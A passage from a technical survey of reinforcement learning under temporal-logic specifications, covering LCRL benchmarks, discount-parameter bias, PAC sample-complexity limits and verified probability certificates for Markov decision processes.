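| Minecraft: wood, grass, iron, table | 100 | 5 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 0.993 | 1 |
| Noisy grid: four regions in order | 1,600 | 5 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Frozen lake: reach a goal | 1,600 | 3 | 5,000 | 9,400 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
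| Frozen lake: four regions in order | 120 | 6 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 0.846 | 0.973 |
| Frozen lake: four regions in order | 400 | 6 | 7,000 | timed out | 0.735 | 0.972 |
| Frozen lake: four regions in order | 1,600 | 6 | 5,000 | timed out | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Pacman, small | 729,000 | 6 | 80,000 | 400,000 | 0.290 | timed out |
| Pacman, large | 4,251,000 | 6 | 180,000 | timed out | 0.282 | timed out |
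| Mars rover, fitted Q-iteration | continuous | 3 | 50 | 170 | 0.991 | none |
| Mars rover, long sequence, DDPG | continuous | 13 | 17,000 | timed out | none | none |
| Cart-pole, DDPG | continuous | 4 | 100 | 420 | none | none |
| Montezuma's Revenge | continuous | 7 | 400,000 | timed out | none | none |

On most of the grids, the estimate is within a few hundredths of the true maximum. The exception is the frozen lake, which has a slippery floor. On its 400-state version, the estimate is 0.735, while the best policy succeeds with probability 0.972. Results also varied widely across the ten training runs. Hasanbeig and colleagues give a standard error of 0.235, but that is too large for ten numbers between 0 and 1 with this average, so the figure is probably some other measure of spread. The high learning rate may be part of the cause.

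The policy may be good even if the estimate is too low, since the agent can choose the right actions with inaccurate values, and it may fall short of the maximum even if the estimate of that maximum is accurate. Running the finished policy many times and counting successes, or analysing it with PRISM, would show how well it performs, but the table reports neither.

In Pacman, the agent must eat two pieces of food in either order while ghosts chase it:

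◇[(f₁ ∧ ◇f₂) ∨ (f₂ ∧ ◇f₁)] ∧ □¬g

Ordinary Q-learning, with a reward for winning and no automaton, failed to find a policy that wins. LCRL found one, but its estimated probability of winning is only 0.29. The starting position is deliberately difficult, and PRISM ran out of time on both versions, so it is unclear how much better a policy could do. Training on the larger version took 3,700 minutes, about two and a half days.

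The paper reports no satisfaction probability, estimated or measured, for the tasks with continuous actions. The table gives only the number of episodes after which learning converged. Measured success rates would be most useful for these tasks because they also lack a convergence theorem.

### The rover on Mars

The 2019 preprint does contain measured success rates. In it, Hasanbeig and colleagues simulate a rover on satellite maps of two canyon regions on Mars, Melas Chasma and Coprates Chasma. The first map covers about 457 by 323 kilometres. The rover chooses a direction and moves a random distance of up to 2 kilometres. Starting from a random safe place, it has to visit a first target p, continue to a second target t and stay there:

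◇(p ∧ ◇t) ∧ □(t → □t) ∧ □(u → □u)

The last part means that a rover never leaves unsafe terrain u once it enters. No place is both unsafe and a target, so the rover must avoid u on the way to a target.

The preprint compares fitted Q-iteration with two alternatives. The Voronoi method divides the map into cells as the rover explores, and then runs ordinary Q-learning on the cells. Fitted value iteration computes values at fixed points on the map and interpolates between them. It needs a simulator that can restart from any of these points, so it is not applicable to an unknown environment. The results for Melas Chasma were:

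| Method | Iterations | Samples | Training time | Success in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | 40 | 7,168 | 96 s | 99% |
| Voronoi, cells of 0.4 km | 2,195 | 27,886 | 1,732 s | 99% |
| Voronoi, cells of 1.2 km | 913 | 7,996 | 273 s | 97% |
| Fitted value iteration | 80 | 40,000 | 4 s | 98% |

The Voronoi method never succeeded at a resolution of 2 kilometres. The other differences in success rate are too small to mean much over 100 trials. Fitted Q-iteration has a clearer advantage in needing less data, although the Voronoi method with 1.2-kilometre cells needs only slightly more.

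### Is learning ten times faster?

In the preprint's abstract, Hasanbeig and colleagues report an improvement of "one order of magnitude" in the number of iterations over existing approaches, where these are available. The main evidence is the patrol on the 5-by-5 grid, where the Rabin-based method of Sadigh and colleagues produced its policy after 600 iterations and LCRL produced the same trajectories after 50, a factor of 12. However, the two methods differ in more than the automaton, since the older one also estimates the transition probabilities.

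The journal paper repeats this comparison in an appendix, but its main table lists 500 episodes for LCRL and 1,000 for the version with a Rabin automaton on the same task. Changing only the automaton therefore doubles the number of episodes. In the 24 experiments where both versions finished, the Rabin version took about 1.7 to 5 times as many episodes as LCRL. In the other five, it ran out of time.

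In the rover experiments, fitted Q-iteration needed 23 to 97 times fewer iterations than the Voronoi method across the two maps, and half as many as fitted value iteration. Each iteration of fitted Q-iteration retrains the networks on all the stored data, however, so the number of iterations is not a direct measure of computation. Fitted Q-iteration needed only 1.1 to 3.9 times fewer samples than the Voronoi method. A tenfold improvement is therefore not typical of these experiments, and the abstract of the journal paper no longer mentions it. The smaller automaton helps consistently, and most on the hardest tasks.

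### Montezuma's Revenge

In the first room of this Atari game, the player has to climb down, jump over a rolling skull, fetch a key and return to open a door. Random play almost never gets that far, and the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned many other Atari games, scored zero on average.

For the preprint, Hasanbeig and colleagues simplified the game enough to use a tabular learning method. They kept the 6 of 18 actions that have an effect and located the objects from the screen's pixels, which left over 700,000 states. A small cyclic state machine tracked the skull's position, and the learner applied what it learned at one skull position to all the others. The formula was ◇(key ∧ ◇door), with further conditions for the skull and for staying at the door. The agent opened the door after 10,000 episodes and more than a day of training.

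The journal version no longer simplifies the actions and uses a deep Q-network together with the automaton. Training took 400,000 episodes and more than 4,000 minutes. Neither version gives a success rate. The comparison with the plain deep Q-network is also uneven, because LCRL receives labels for objects such as the key and the door, and the order in which they matter. The formula is meant to supply this knowledge, but the result therefore shows the value of the knowledge more than the strength of the learner.

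### Gradients through a simulator

The main practical obstacle is still that the reward arrives only at the end of a long task. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) address this with simulators that compute how a small change in an action would change later states. Learning can use this information only if the reward also changes smoothly, but an automaton jumps from one state to the next.

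They therefore make the labels soft. A label holds if a quantity g(s), such as the distance inside the edge of a parking bay, is positive. The soft version holds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g(s))), which is 0.5 at the edge, 0.73 one metre inside and 0.27 one metre outside. The automaton then has a probability of being in each of its states, and the reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states.

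In the example, a car brakes from 10 m/s and must stop in a bay without first driving onto the grass behind it. Any constant deceleration between 2.5 and 5 m/s² works. Below 2.5 m/s², the ordinary return hardly changes with deceleration, so a learner that relies on noisy samples can easily adjust the deceleration in the wrong direction. The simulator's gradients are much less noisy.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a cart-pole and three simulated legged robots, which had to keep their torso above a safe height, speed up and then stop. On the cart-pole, the two learners that use simulator gradients reached a return above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, within 20 million steps. One of the two standard learners, which don't use these gradients, learned nothing useful in any of five training runs of 100 million steps, and the other failed in one run. On the two-legged "Cheetah", the gradient-based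 learners exceeded 0.9, while the others stopped improving at lower returns. With the ordinary reward instead of soft labels, the gradient-based learners mostly did worse than the standard ones, which suggests that the soft labels were responsible for the gain.

These numbers are returns, which Bozkurt and colleagues use as a stand-in for the satisfaction probability. The theory covers the reward and not the learned policy. For exact labels, the first theorem is a limit result like LCRL's Theorem 1. A second theorem bounds the gap between the exact and soft returns by

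1 / (1 + (1 − β)/(1 − p)ⁿ),

where n is the number of labels, β is the discount at accepting states, and p is the soft probability of a label that holds by a chosen margin.

Misjudging one label can be enough to exceed the theorem's bound, although the proof assumes that the worst case is misjudging all n labels at once. Suppose the task is to reach a state where both a and b hold, and on some run b clearly holds but a narrowly fails, with a soft probability of 0.01. At every step, another 1% of the remaining probability moves to the accepting state. With p = 0.99 and β = 0.99, the theorem allows a gap of about 0.01. But if the discount at other states is 0.999, this run has a soft return of roughly 0.9, although it never completes the task. An agent could therefore earn nearly full reward by waiting beside its target, so users should check the final policy against the exact labels.

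### Formulas that the agent has not seen

LCRL learns a policy for one formula at a time, so each new task requires new training. Several recent methods train a single agent on many formulas and then apply it to others. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these methods in 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments. The table shows the share of test runs that satisfied the formula, first for formulas like those in training and then for unfamiliar ones. Each figure averages five training runs with 100 test runs each.

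| Method | What guides the agent | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the remaining formula | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals from a heuristic search | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | a learned summary of the automaton | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of subgoals | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
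| GenZ-LTL | the current subgoal only | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

GenZ-LTL, the agent that receives the least information about the formula, generalises best. A new formula may have an unfamiliar structure, but its individual steps, such as "reach green and avoid blue", resemble steps from training. GenZ-LTL also treats the things to avoid as hard constraints, which makes a large difference on tasks that never end. No finite test can confirm that an agent will visit a region infinitely often, so Guo and colleagues count visits to accepting states and violations of the formula's safety part. When the agent had to keep returning to several letters, GenZ-LTL violated safety in 3% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GCRL-LTL in 56%.

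Success fell again when several agents shared one formula. The policies had been trained alone, and even GenZ-LTL reached only 69% success on tasks that required the agents to cooperate. All of these results are frequencies measured on sampled layouts, and the benchmark provides no guarantee for any particular formula.

### Deadlines and real-valued signals

LTL has no clock, so "reach the goal within ten seconds" is awkward to express. Signal temporal logic adds time windows to the operators and replaces labels with conditions on real-valued quantities. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) turn such a formula into a tube, a region of the state space that moves and changes shape over time. They choose the tube so that every trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. The agent observes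 its state and the time. Its reward is negative outside the tube and, inside it, grows with distance from the wall. The agent therefore needs no automaton or memory of the past. They apply the method to a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft.

The guarantee holds only if the learned policy stays inside the tube, and nothing ensures that it does. A policy can earn a high total reward despite briefly leaving the tube, because the agent can make up for the exit by staying near the centre at other times. For box-shaped tubes, Jagabathula and colleagues add up a separate reward term for each dimension, so the reward can be positive even while the agent is outside the tube in one dimension. It is easy to check whether a recorded trajectory stays inside. They assume that the system is deterministic, so if the trained policy is deterministic too, one complete run shows whether it satisfies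 the formula from that starting point.

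## What the learned guarantee depends on: the discount and the amount of data

LCRL's main theorem holds for a discount η "close enough to 1", and its table-based learner converges with unlimited data. In practice, a user has to choose one value of η and a finite number of steps, and a single rare event can make both choices wrong.

Suppose a robot in a loop can choose between two actions. The action "stay" returns it to the loop with probability 0.999999 and drops it into a pit with probability 10⁻⁶. The action "leave" takes it to a permanently safe place with probability 0.9 and into the pit with probability 0.1. The task is □¬pit, "never enter the pit". Leaving at once satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, and no policy does better. Always staying satisfies it with probability 0, because the robot eventually falls into the pit with probability 1.

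### What a fixed discount gets wrong

The automaton for □¬pit stays in its accepting state until it reads "pit", so an LCRL agent gets a reward at every safe step. A run that fails after J rewards still counts as 1 − η^J of a success, which for η = 0.99 and a thousand rewards is 99.996%. Under "always stay", a run collects about a million rewards on average before the fall. If p is the probability of a leak, the average credit is about

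(1 − η)/(1 − η + ηp).

With p = 10⁻⁶ this is 0.9999, although the true satisfaction probability is 0. Leaving is worth only 0.9, so the agent stays.

The order reverses only when 1 − η falls below about 9p, so here η must exceed 0.999991. A leak of one in a billion would require η above 0.999999991. Whatever value of η the user picks, some environment has a leak small enough to mislead the learner.

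Hahn and colleagues avoid discounting by turning the task into one of reaching a target state t, which they add to the product MDP. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ and continues as usual with probability ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. The agent tries to maximise the probability of reaching t. A run with J accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1 − ζ^J. This equals LCRL's credit with ζ in place of η, so the two methods have the same bias.

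The proof by Hahn and colleagues shows that ζ is close enough to 1 to give the right policy whenever (1 − ζ)f < δ. Here δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the best non-optimal policy, among deterministic memoryless policies on the product. The factor f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that a run makes before it settles in a recurrent class. In the leaking loop, δ is 0.9 and f is a million, so the condition requires ζ to exceed 0.9999991, which is about ten times stricter than necessary. However, δ and f are not available to the learner.

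However, if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works in theory, because only such a policy is certain to reach t. If "leave" always succeeded, it would reach t with probability 1, compared with 0.9999 for "always stay". The learner would still have to detect this difference in noisy samples.

An experiment by Hahn and colleagues shows how hard that can be. Their model "deferred" has 41 states and a single decision. One choice leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a dead end. The other leads through a chain with no accepting transitions to a place where the run is sure to satisfy the formula. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each. For small ζ, its estimates for the two choices were equal and it mixed them, which satisfies the formula with probability 0.5. As ζ grew, it switched abruptly to the right choice, but its estimate for the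 wrong one fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. In 19 of their 21 test models, the best policy succeeds with probability 1, so these models provide little evidence about the harder case where that probability is below 1.

### Two discounts, and the trouble with a discount of 1

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses one discount, γ_B, at accepting states and another, γ, everywhere else. The reward at an accepting state is 1 − γ_B, so a run that visits accepting states infinitely often has a return close to 1. The paper proves that the value of a policy approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0.

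The condition balances two errors. Failing runs get too much credit if γ_B is too low, as in the leaking loop, and slow successful runs get too little if γ is too low. With the discounts used in the experiments, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, a patrol that never fails has a value of 0.99 if it reaches its accepting state every 10 steps, but only about 0.50 if it takes 1,000 steps per round. A fast policy that succeeds 60% of the time would have a higher value than the slower patrol. To avoid this, γ has to approach 1 faster than γ_B does.

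Here too, the best policy for the return is also the best for the formula beyond a threshold, and that threshold depends on unknown quantities, including the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies. The chosen values worked for the test tasks. On a small grid, the robot learned to take a longer route that is certain to succeed instead of a short cut with a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. This took 100,000 episodes with a learning rate that fell to 0.001.

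LCRL's 2023 version sets the discount to 1 at every step without a reward, which removes the penalty for slowness. But Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show that the Bellman equation can then have more than one solution. Q-learning searches for values that satisfy this equation, in which the value of a state equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For a state that only leads back to itself, with no reward and a discount of 1, the equation reduces to V = V, which any number satisfies.

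In their example, an agent chooses between an accepting state and a useless one, and both states lead only to themselves. The accepting state has value 1. The useless state should have value 0, but the equation also allows 2, which would make the agent choose the useless state. Xuan and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy, the solution is unique if γ is below 1, or if the value is set to 0 in every recurrent class without accepting states.

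A table that starts at zero meets this condition automatically, since the value of a useless state stays at zero. Starting the table at 1, a common way to encourage exploration, violates the condition, and Bozkurt and colleagues point out that undiscounted Q-learning for a reachability task can then never lower any of its estimates. A neural network starts with arbitrary values, so it doesn't guarantee the condition either. LCRL ends an episode when the automaton can no longer accept, which handles some useless states. But if a robot gets stuck in a corner while the automaton could still accept on reaching the goal, the automaton's state doesn't show that the task has become impossible.

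### Average rewards instead of discounted ones

All these schemes work for parameters beyond some threshold, and the threshold depends on the environment. Better design cannot fully remove this dependence, because no translation from LTL to discounted rewards preserves the best policy in every environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the limit-average reward, which is the average reward per step over an infinitely long run. In the leaking loop, with a reward of 1 for every safe step, "always stay" now gets an average of exactly 0, because the safe steps are a vanishing share of an infinite run, and "leave" gets exactly 0.9.

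This average is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can wait at home or drive to the station and back. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a run with one visit has the same average as a run with none, since both consist almost entirely of waiting at home. No such reward can therefore express the task, even when all the transition probabilities are known.

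The solution is a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads the transitions and lets the reward depend on its state. For the petrol station, it tracks whether there have been no visits, one visit or more than one, and gives a reward of 1 per step only while there has been exactly one.

For an arbitrary LTL formula, the machine must detect when a run is succeeding. An accepting end component is a set of product states and actions in which the agent can stay forever, visit every state again and again, and thereby satisfy the formula. Giving a reward of 1 for every step inside such a component is not enough, because the agent could circle among states that are not accepting and still get the full reward. Le and colleagues instead select smaller components with only one action per state, so that following one of them forever guarantees acceptance. Only runs that eventually commit to such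 a component have an average reward of 1. The reward does not depend on how often a run visits accepting states, so infrequent visits do not lower it.

The full construction can be built without knowing the transition probabilities, or even which transitions are possible. Le and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability, with no threshold to meet.

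However, learning a policy for average rewards is harder than for discounted ones, so the algorithm by Le and colleagues approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems, with a discount that moves towards 1. The user no longer has to guess a single discount, and Le and colleagues prove that the values of the learned policies converge to the optimum. This was the first such proof for LTL in environments the learner knows nothing about. They report no experiments, and the proof does not establish how far along the sequence a given run has to go.

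Shao (2025) presents a new Q-learning method for LTL in the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*. According to Shao, earlier methods with optimality proofs are impractical because nobody knows how to choose their key parameters and because they need too much data.

### Why no fixed amount of data is enough

Suppose the robot in the leaking loop tries "stay" 100,000 times. With probability 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.90, it never falls. Its records are then indistinguishable from those of a loop without a leak, in which "always stay" would satisfy □¬pit with probability 1. A learner that estimates probabilities by counting would put the leak probability at 0 instead of 0.000001, and the satisfaction probability at 1 instead of 0.

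Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this problem affects nearly all of LTL. They consider PAC guarantees in which the number of samples depends only on the numbers of states and actions, the permitted error ε and the permitted failure probability δ, and grows at most polynomially. An algorithm with such a guarantee exists for a formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the labels from the first H steps always determine whether a run satisfies it.

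"a holds now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. The formula □¬pit is not finitary, because a run that has been safe so far can still fail. "Eventually goal" is not finitary either, because although a finite run can confirm it by reaching the goal, there is no deadline after which failure is certain. The same applies to ¬hazard U goal, the formula from the three-state example.

The proof uses two environments that are almost identical. In both, the agent waits in a state g and wants to reach a state h. It has two actions, and each leaves it at g with probability 1 − p. In the first environment, action 1 leads to h with probability p, and action 2 leads with probability p to a dead end. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. The argument then has three steps:

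1. In each environment, the right action, repeated forever, reaches h with probability 1. Whatever policy the agent follows, its success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. A policy can therefore be within ε of the optimum in only one of them, for any ε below 0.5.
2. If the agent has never left g during learning, its data are equally likely in both environments. In at least one of them, the algorithm then picks a good policy with probability at most 0.5.
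3. After N samples, the probability of never having left g is at least (1 − p)^N. The algorithm therefore fails in one of the environments with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N.

To keep this below δ, the algorithm needs at least

N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 1,609 samples if p = 0.001 and 1.6 million if p = 10⁻⁶. As p approaches 0, the number grows without limit, while the numbers of states and actions stay the same. No bound that leaves out p can be correct. The result holds even if the learner can restart from any state it likes.

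Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary by choosing suitable labels. Each such formula has a repeating sequence of labels that satisfies it, but after any number of repetitions, a different continuation would violate it, or the reverse. For □¬pit, the repeating label is "no pit" and the different continuation enters the pit. They put the repeating labels on the waiting states and one of the two outcomes, and the labels of the different continuation on the other outcome. Satisfying the formula is then the same as reaching h.

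This result concerns the worst case. In the three-state example, "fast" enters the hazard once in twenty tries, and a few hundred samples are enough to detect this. But a learner that does not know p cannot tell whether its environment is easy or hard. Yang and colleagues ran earlier algorithms, including those of Hahn and Bozkurt, on the twin environments with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a good policy in 90% of trials rose steeply as p fell. They did not test LCRL.

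Ordinary discounted rewards allow PAC guarantees because the discount makes rewards after a certain time negligible. If p is tiny, the agent will probably leave g so late that either action has a return close to 0, so the wrong choice barely reduces the return. Yang and colleagues therefore conjecture that the reward schemes for LTL are PAC-learnable at any fixed setting of their parameters. This is plausible for the two-discount scheme with γ below 1, but it cannot be true for the reduction of Hahn and colleagues or for LCRL's 2023 discount, because waiting does not reduce the return in either. In the twin environments, the scaled return under both is exactly the probability of reaching h, so the lower bound on N applies unchanged.

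### What extra knowledge makes possible

The impossibility no longer holds if the user knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. Suppose every transition in the environment has probability either 0 or at least 0.01. A leak in "stay" would then go unnoticed for n steps with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. After 459 steps without a leak, this bound is below 1%, so the user can conclude with 99% confidence that the loop is closed.

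This confidence holds only if the assumed lower bound on the leak is correct. In the loop with a leak of 10⁻⁶, 459 steps would almost always pass without a fall, and the user would wrongly declare the loop safe. With a correct lower bound of 10⁻⁶, the user would need 4.6 million steps for the same confidence.

Three kinds of knowledge have led to PAC algorithms:

- **The minimum transition probability.** Brázdil and colleagues (2014) and Ashok and colleagues (2019) assume a known lower bound on all nonzero probabilities. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues can also stop when its time runs out and report the error ε that it has reached. In the worst case this is 1, which says nothing.
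- **A mixing time.** Perez and colleagues (2023) rely on a parameter of this type, which describes how long the system takes to show its long-run behaviour. Fu and Topcu (2014) had already used the time until the system reaches a steady state.
- **An expected distance.** Svoboda and colleagues (2024) use the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target on runs that reach it.

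In the twin environments, all three are equivalent. The agent needs 1/p steps on average to leave g, so an upper bound on any of these times gives a lower bound on p. They differ in larger environments. For example, if a system contains one very rare transition that hardly affects the task, the minimum probability is tiny but the distance to the target is short.

Users can also change the task to something like "stay safe for 10,000 steps", which is what they need for many robots. This task is finitary, so a PAC algorithm exists for it. In the leaking loop, "always stay" satisfies it with probability 0.99, which is better than leaving. In plain LTL, the formula would have 10,000 parts, but several specification languages have shorter notation for such deadlines.

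### An algorithm that guesses the missing number

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) start from the PAC algorithm that needs the minimum transition probability, and replace the known value with a series of guesses. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that every nonzero probability is at least 1/2^k, and it aims for a policy within 1/2^k of the optimum with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k. The task is to reach a set of target states. They argue that this also covers LTL, since known methods reduce LTL tasks to reachability.

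Each stage has four steps:

1. **Simulate.** The algorithm runs the system many times, mostly with the actions that looked best in the previous stage and sometimes with random ones. It counts how often each transition occurs.
2. **Estimate.** It subtracts a safety margin from each observed frequency. After 1,000 tries of an action and with a permitted error of 1%, the margin is about 0.05.
3. **Bound.** It computes a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of reaching the target. The margins leave some probability unassigned, which counts as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper one.
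4. **Choose.** It extracts a deterministic memoryless policy from the upper bounds.

Loops need special treatment in the third step. If two states lead only to each other and neither is a target, their upper bounds start at 1 and stay there, because each is computed from the other. This is the same ambiguity that Xuan and colleagues found in LTL rewards. To let the bounds fall, the algorithm merges each loop into a single state. Before merging, it uses the calculation behind the 459 steps to make it unlikely that it has missed an exit, and divides the permitted error among all the transitions that could exist. For 400 pairs of state and action, a minimum probability of 0.01 and a total error of 1%, this raises the requirement from 459 to 1,513 tries of each pair.

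The convergence proof has three parts. First, once 1/2^k is below the true minimum probability, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. For the leaking loop, this happens at stage 20. Second, there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the second-best. Once 1/2^k is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy must be exactly optimal. Third, the failure probabilities 1/2^k have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Together, these imply that with probability 1, every policy learned after some stage is optimal.

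This is stronger than the result of Le and colleagues, in which the values converge but the policies could remain slightly worse than optimal forever. The guarantee is still asymptotic, because the decisive stage depends on the minimum probability and the gap. Palasamudram and colleagues give a lower bound for the gap, but it is extremely conservative. In the three-state example, with the hazard treated as a dead end, "always slow" and "always fast" differ by 1/11, and the theory's conditions are met from stage 5. The general bound guarantees only a gap of at least about 10⁻²¹, which would mean waiting until stage 70.

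The proof also requires far more simulations than anyone could run. Even for a horizon of ten steps, the formula for stage 5 gives more than 10³⁷ samples of each relevant transition. The program that Palasamudram and colleagues tested uses a much smaller number of simulations, which grows with the square of k and with the number of states found so far, and it detects loops with a rule of thumb. The theorem therefore does not cover this program.

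The experiments cover nine standard verification models, with ten runs on each. The table shows six of these models. "Stage" and "samples" mark when the learned policy stopped improving.

| Model | States | States visited | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ring (IJ 3) | 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
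| Mutual exclusion (Rabin 3) | 27,766 | 3.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Shared channel (CSMA 2-2) | 1,038 | 93% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Address assignment (Zeroconf) | 670 | 14% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

The policies are optimal or very nearly optimal in all nine models, sometimes after the program has visited only a small part of the state space. In Zeroconf the best probability is 0, so every policy is optimal and the result doesn't test the method. The shared channel model has about a thousand states but still required more than half a billion samples.

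On the dining philosophers problem, the policy is optimal from stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds only begin to converge around stage 16. Users therefore can't tell from the bounds that the policy is good until long after the program has found it. Even with the full number of simulations and a correct guess of the minimum probability, stage 2 would guarantee only that the policy is within 0.25 of the optimum, with probability 0.75.

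## Certificates about runs that a third party can check

Someone who knows the transition probabilities can take a learner's policy at any moment, even before the learner converges, and prove a bound on the probability that a run satisfies the task. The proof, or certificate, can be a list of numbers or a function. Akshay and colleagues build certificates for requirements on distributions, using ranking functions that decrease from one distribution to the next. The certificates below concern single runs, so a guarantee can be checkable whether or not it is about distributions.

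### Fixed-point certificates for finite MDPs

In the three-state example with the task ¬hazard U goal, a run in the product MDP succeeds if it reaches "done". Under "always fast", the probability v of success from the start satisfies v = 0.5 + 0.45v, so v = 10/11, as before.

Chatterjee and colleagues replace this equation with inequalities. Their certificate gives every state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1. Let B(x)(s) be 1 if s is a target state, and otherwise the average of x over the next states, weighted by their probabilities.

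To certify an upper bound, x must satisfy B(x)(s) ≤ x(s) at every state s. Let x be 1 at "done", 0 at the failed states and 0.91 at the start. At the start, 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.91 = 0.9095 ≤ 0.91, so "always fast" succeeds with probability at most 0.91. Applying B n times to a vector of zeros gives the probabilities of reaching the target in fewer than n steps. The zero vector is at most x, B preserves order, and B(x) ≤ x, so these probabilities are at most x for every n, which makes x an upper bound.

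Reversing the inequality is not enough to certify a lower bound. The value 0.909 satisfies the reversed inequality, since 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.909 = 0.90905 ≥ 0.909. But a vector with 1 at every state also satisfies it, which would wrongly certify that "always fast" never fails. This happens because the reversed inequality, like the undiscounted Bellman equation, holds for any value at the failed states.

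The certificate for a lower bound therefore includes a ranking function r, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. A target state may have rank 0. Any other state needs a rank at least one higher than the lowest rank among its next states, and only states with a finite rank may have a positive x. The state (goal, failed) leads only to itself, so its rank must be at least one higher than itself. Only infinity satisfies this, so x must be 0 there. The start has rank 1 because "done" is one step away. With these ranks, 0.909 is a valid lower bound.

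When the policy is not fixed, the inequalities range over the actions:

- **Every policy succeeds with probability at least x.** The inequality must hold for each action. For x = 0.909, "fast" gives 0.90905 and "slow" gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.909 = 0.927. Even a policy with memory therefore cannot do worse than 0.909.
- **Some policy succeeds with probability at least x.** One action per state is enough, but the ranks must follow actions that satisfy the inequality. For x = 1, "slow" gives exactly 1 and "fast" only 0.95, so the checker can read the policy "always slow" from the numbers.

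Certificates for expected rewards work similarly, but now the upper bounds need the ranking function. Suppose each step adds a reward of 1 until the system reaches the goal, by any route. Under "always fast", the values 2 for the start, 1 for the hazard and 0 for the goal satisfy 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95 ≤ 2, so the system needs at most two steps on average. Chatterjee and colleagues assign infinite reward to a run that never reaches the goal. Without ranks, a state that loops forever with reward 0 could pass with an upper bound of 0, even though its expected reward is infinite under this definition.

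### The verified checker and its cost

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that these certificates are sound, and generated from the proof a checker that uses exact fractions. Users still have to trust the software that turns a model description into a list of transitions and the code that reads the files.

Rounding can make a certificate invalid. If a program rounds 10/11 up to 0.9091, the lower bound fails because 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.9091 = 0.909095, which is less than 0.9091. Ordinary interval iteration, which narrows a lower and an upper bound with floating-point numbers, produced many invalid certificates for this reason. It helps to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and to mix each new vector with the old one so that the values change more smoothly.

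They added certificates to the model checker Storm and tested it on 447 benchmark instances, with a limit of 15 minutes and a required relative precision of one in a million. Exact policy iteration or the modified interval iteration certified 396 of them. Producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as plain exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as plain interval iteration. Checking the certificate with the verified program roughly doubled the total time. Checking took a few seconds for models with about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million, much of it spent reading the file. Above ten million states, Storm usually ran out of time before producing a certificate. The certificates also exposed bugs in Storm's new code during development.

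### Supermartingales for continuous states

For continuous states, a supermartingale certificate uses a function V of the state instead of a list of numbers. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use such a function to prove that a run reaches a target without first entering an unsafe region, with probability at least p. Their reach-avoid supermartingale has to meet four conditions:

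1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every initial state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is lower than the current one by at least some fixed ε > 0.

The three-state example is finite, but it shows how the conditions work. To prove that "always fast" succeeds with probability at least 0.9, let V be 1 at the start, 0 at the goal and 10 at the hazard. From the start, the expected next value is 0.45 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.95, a fall of 0.05. From the hazard, V falls from 10 to 0.

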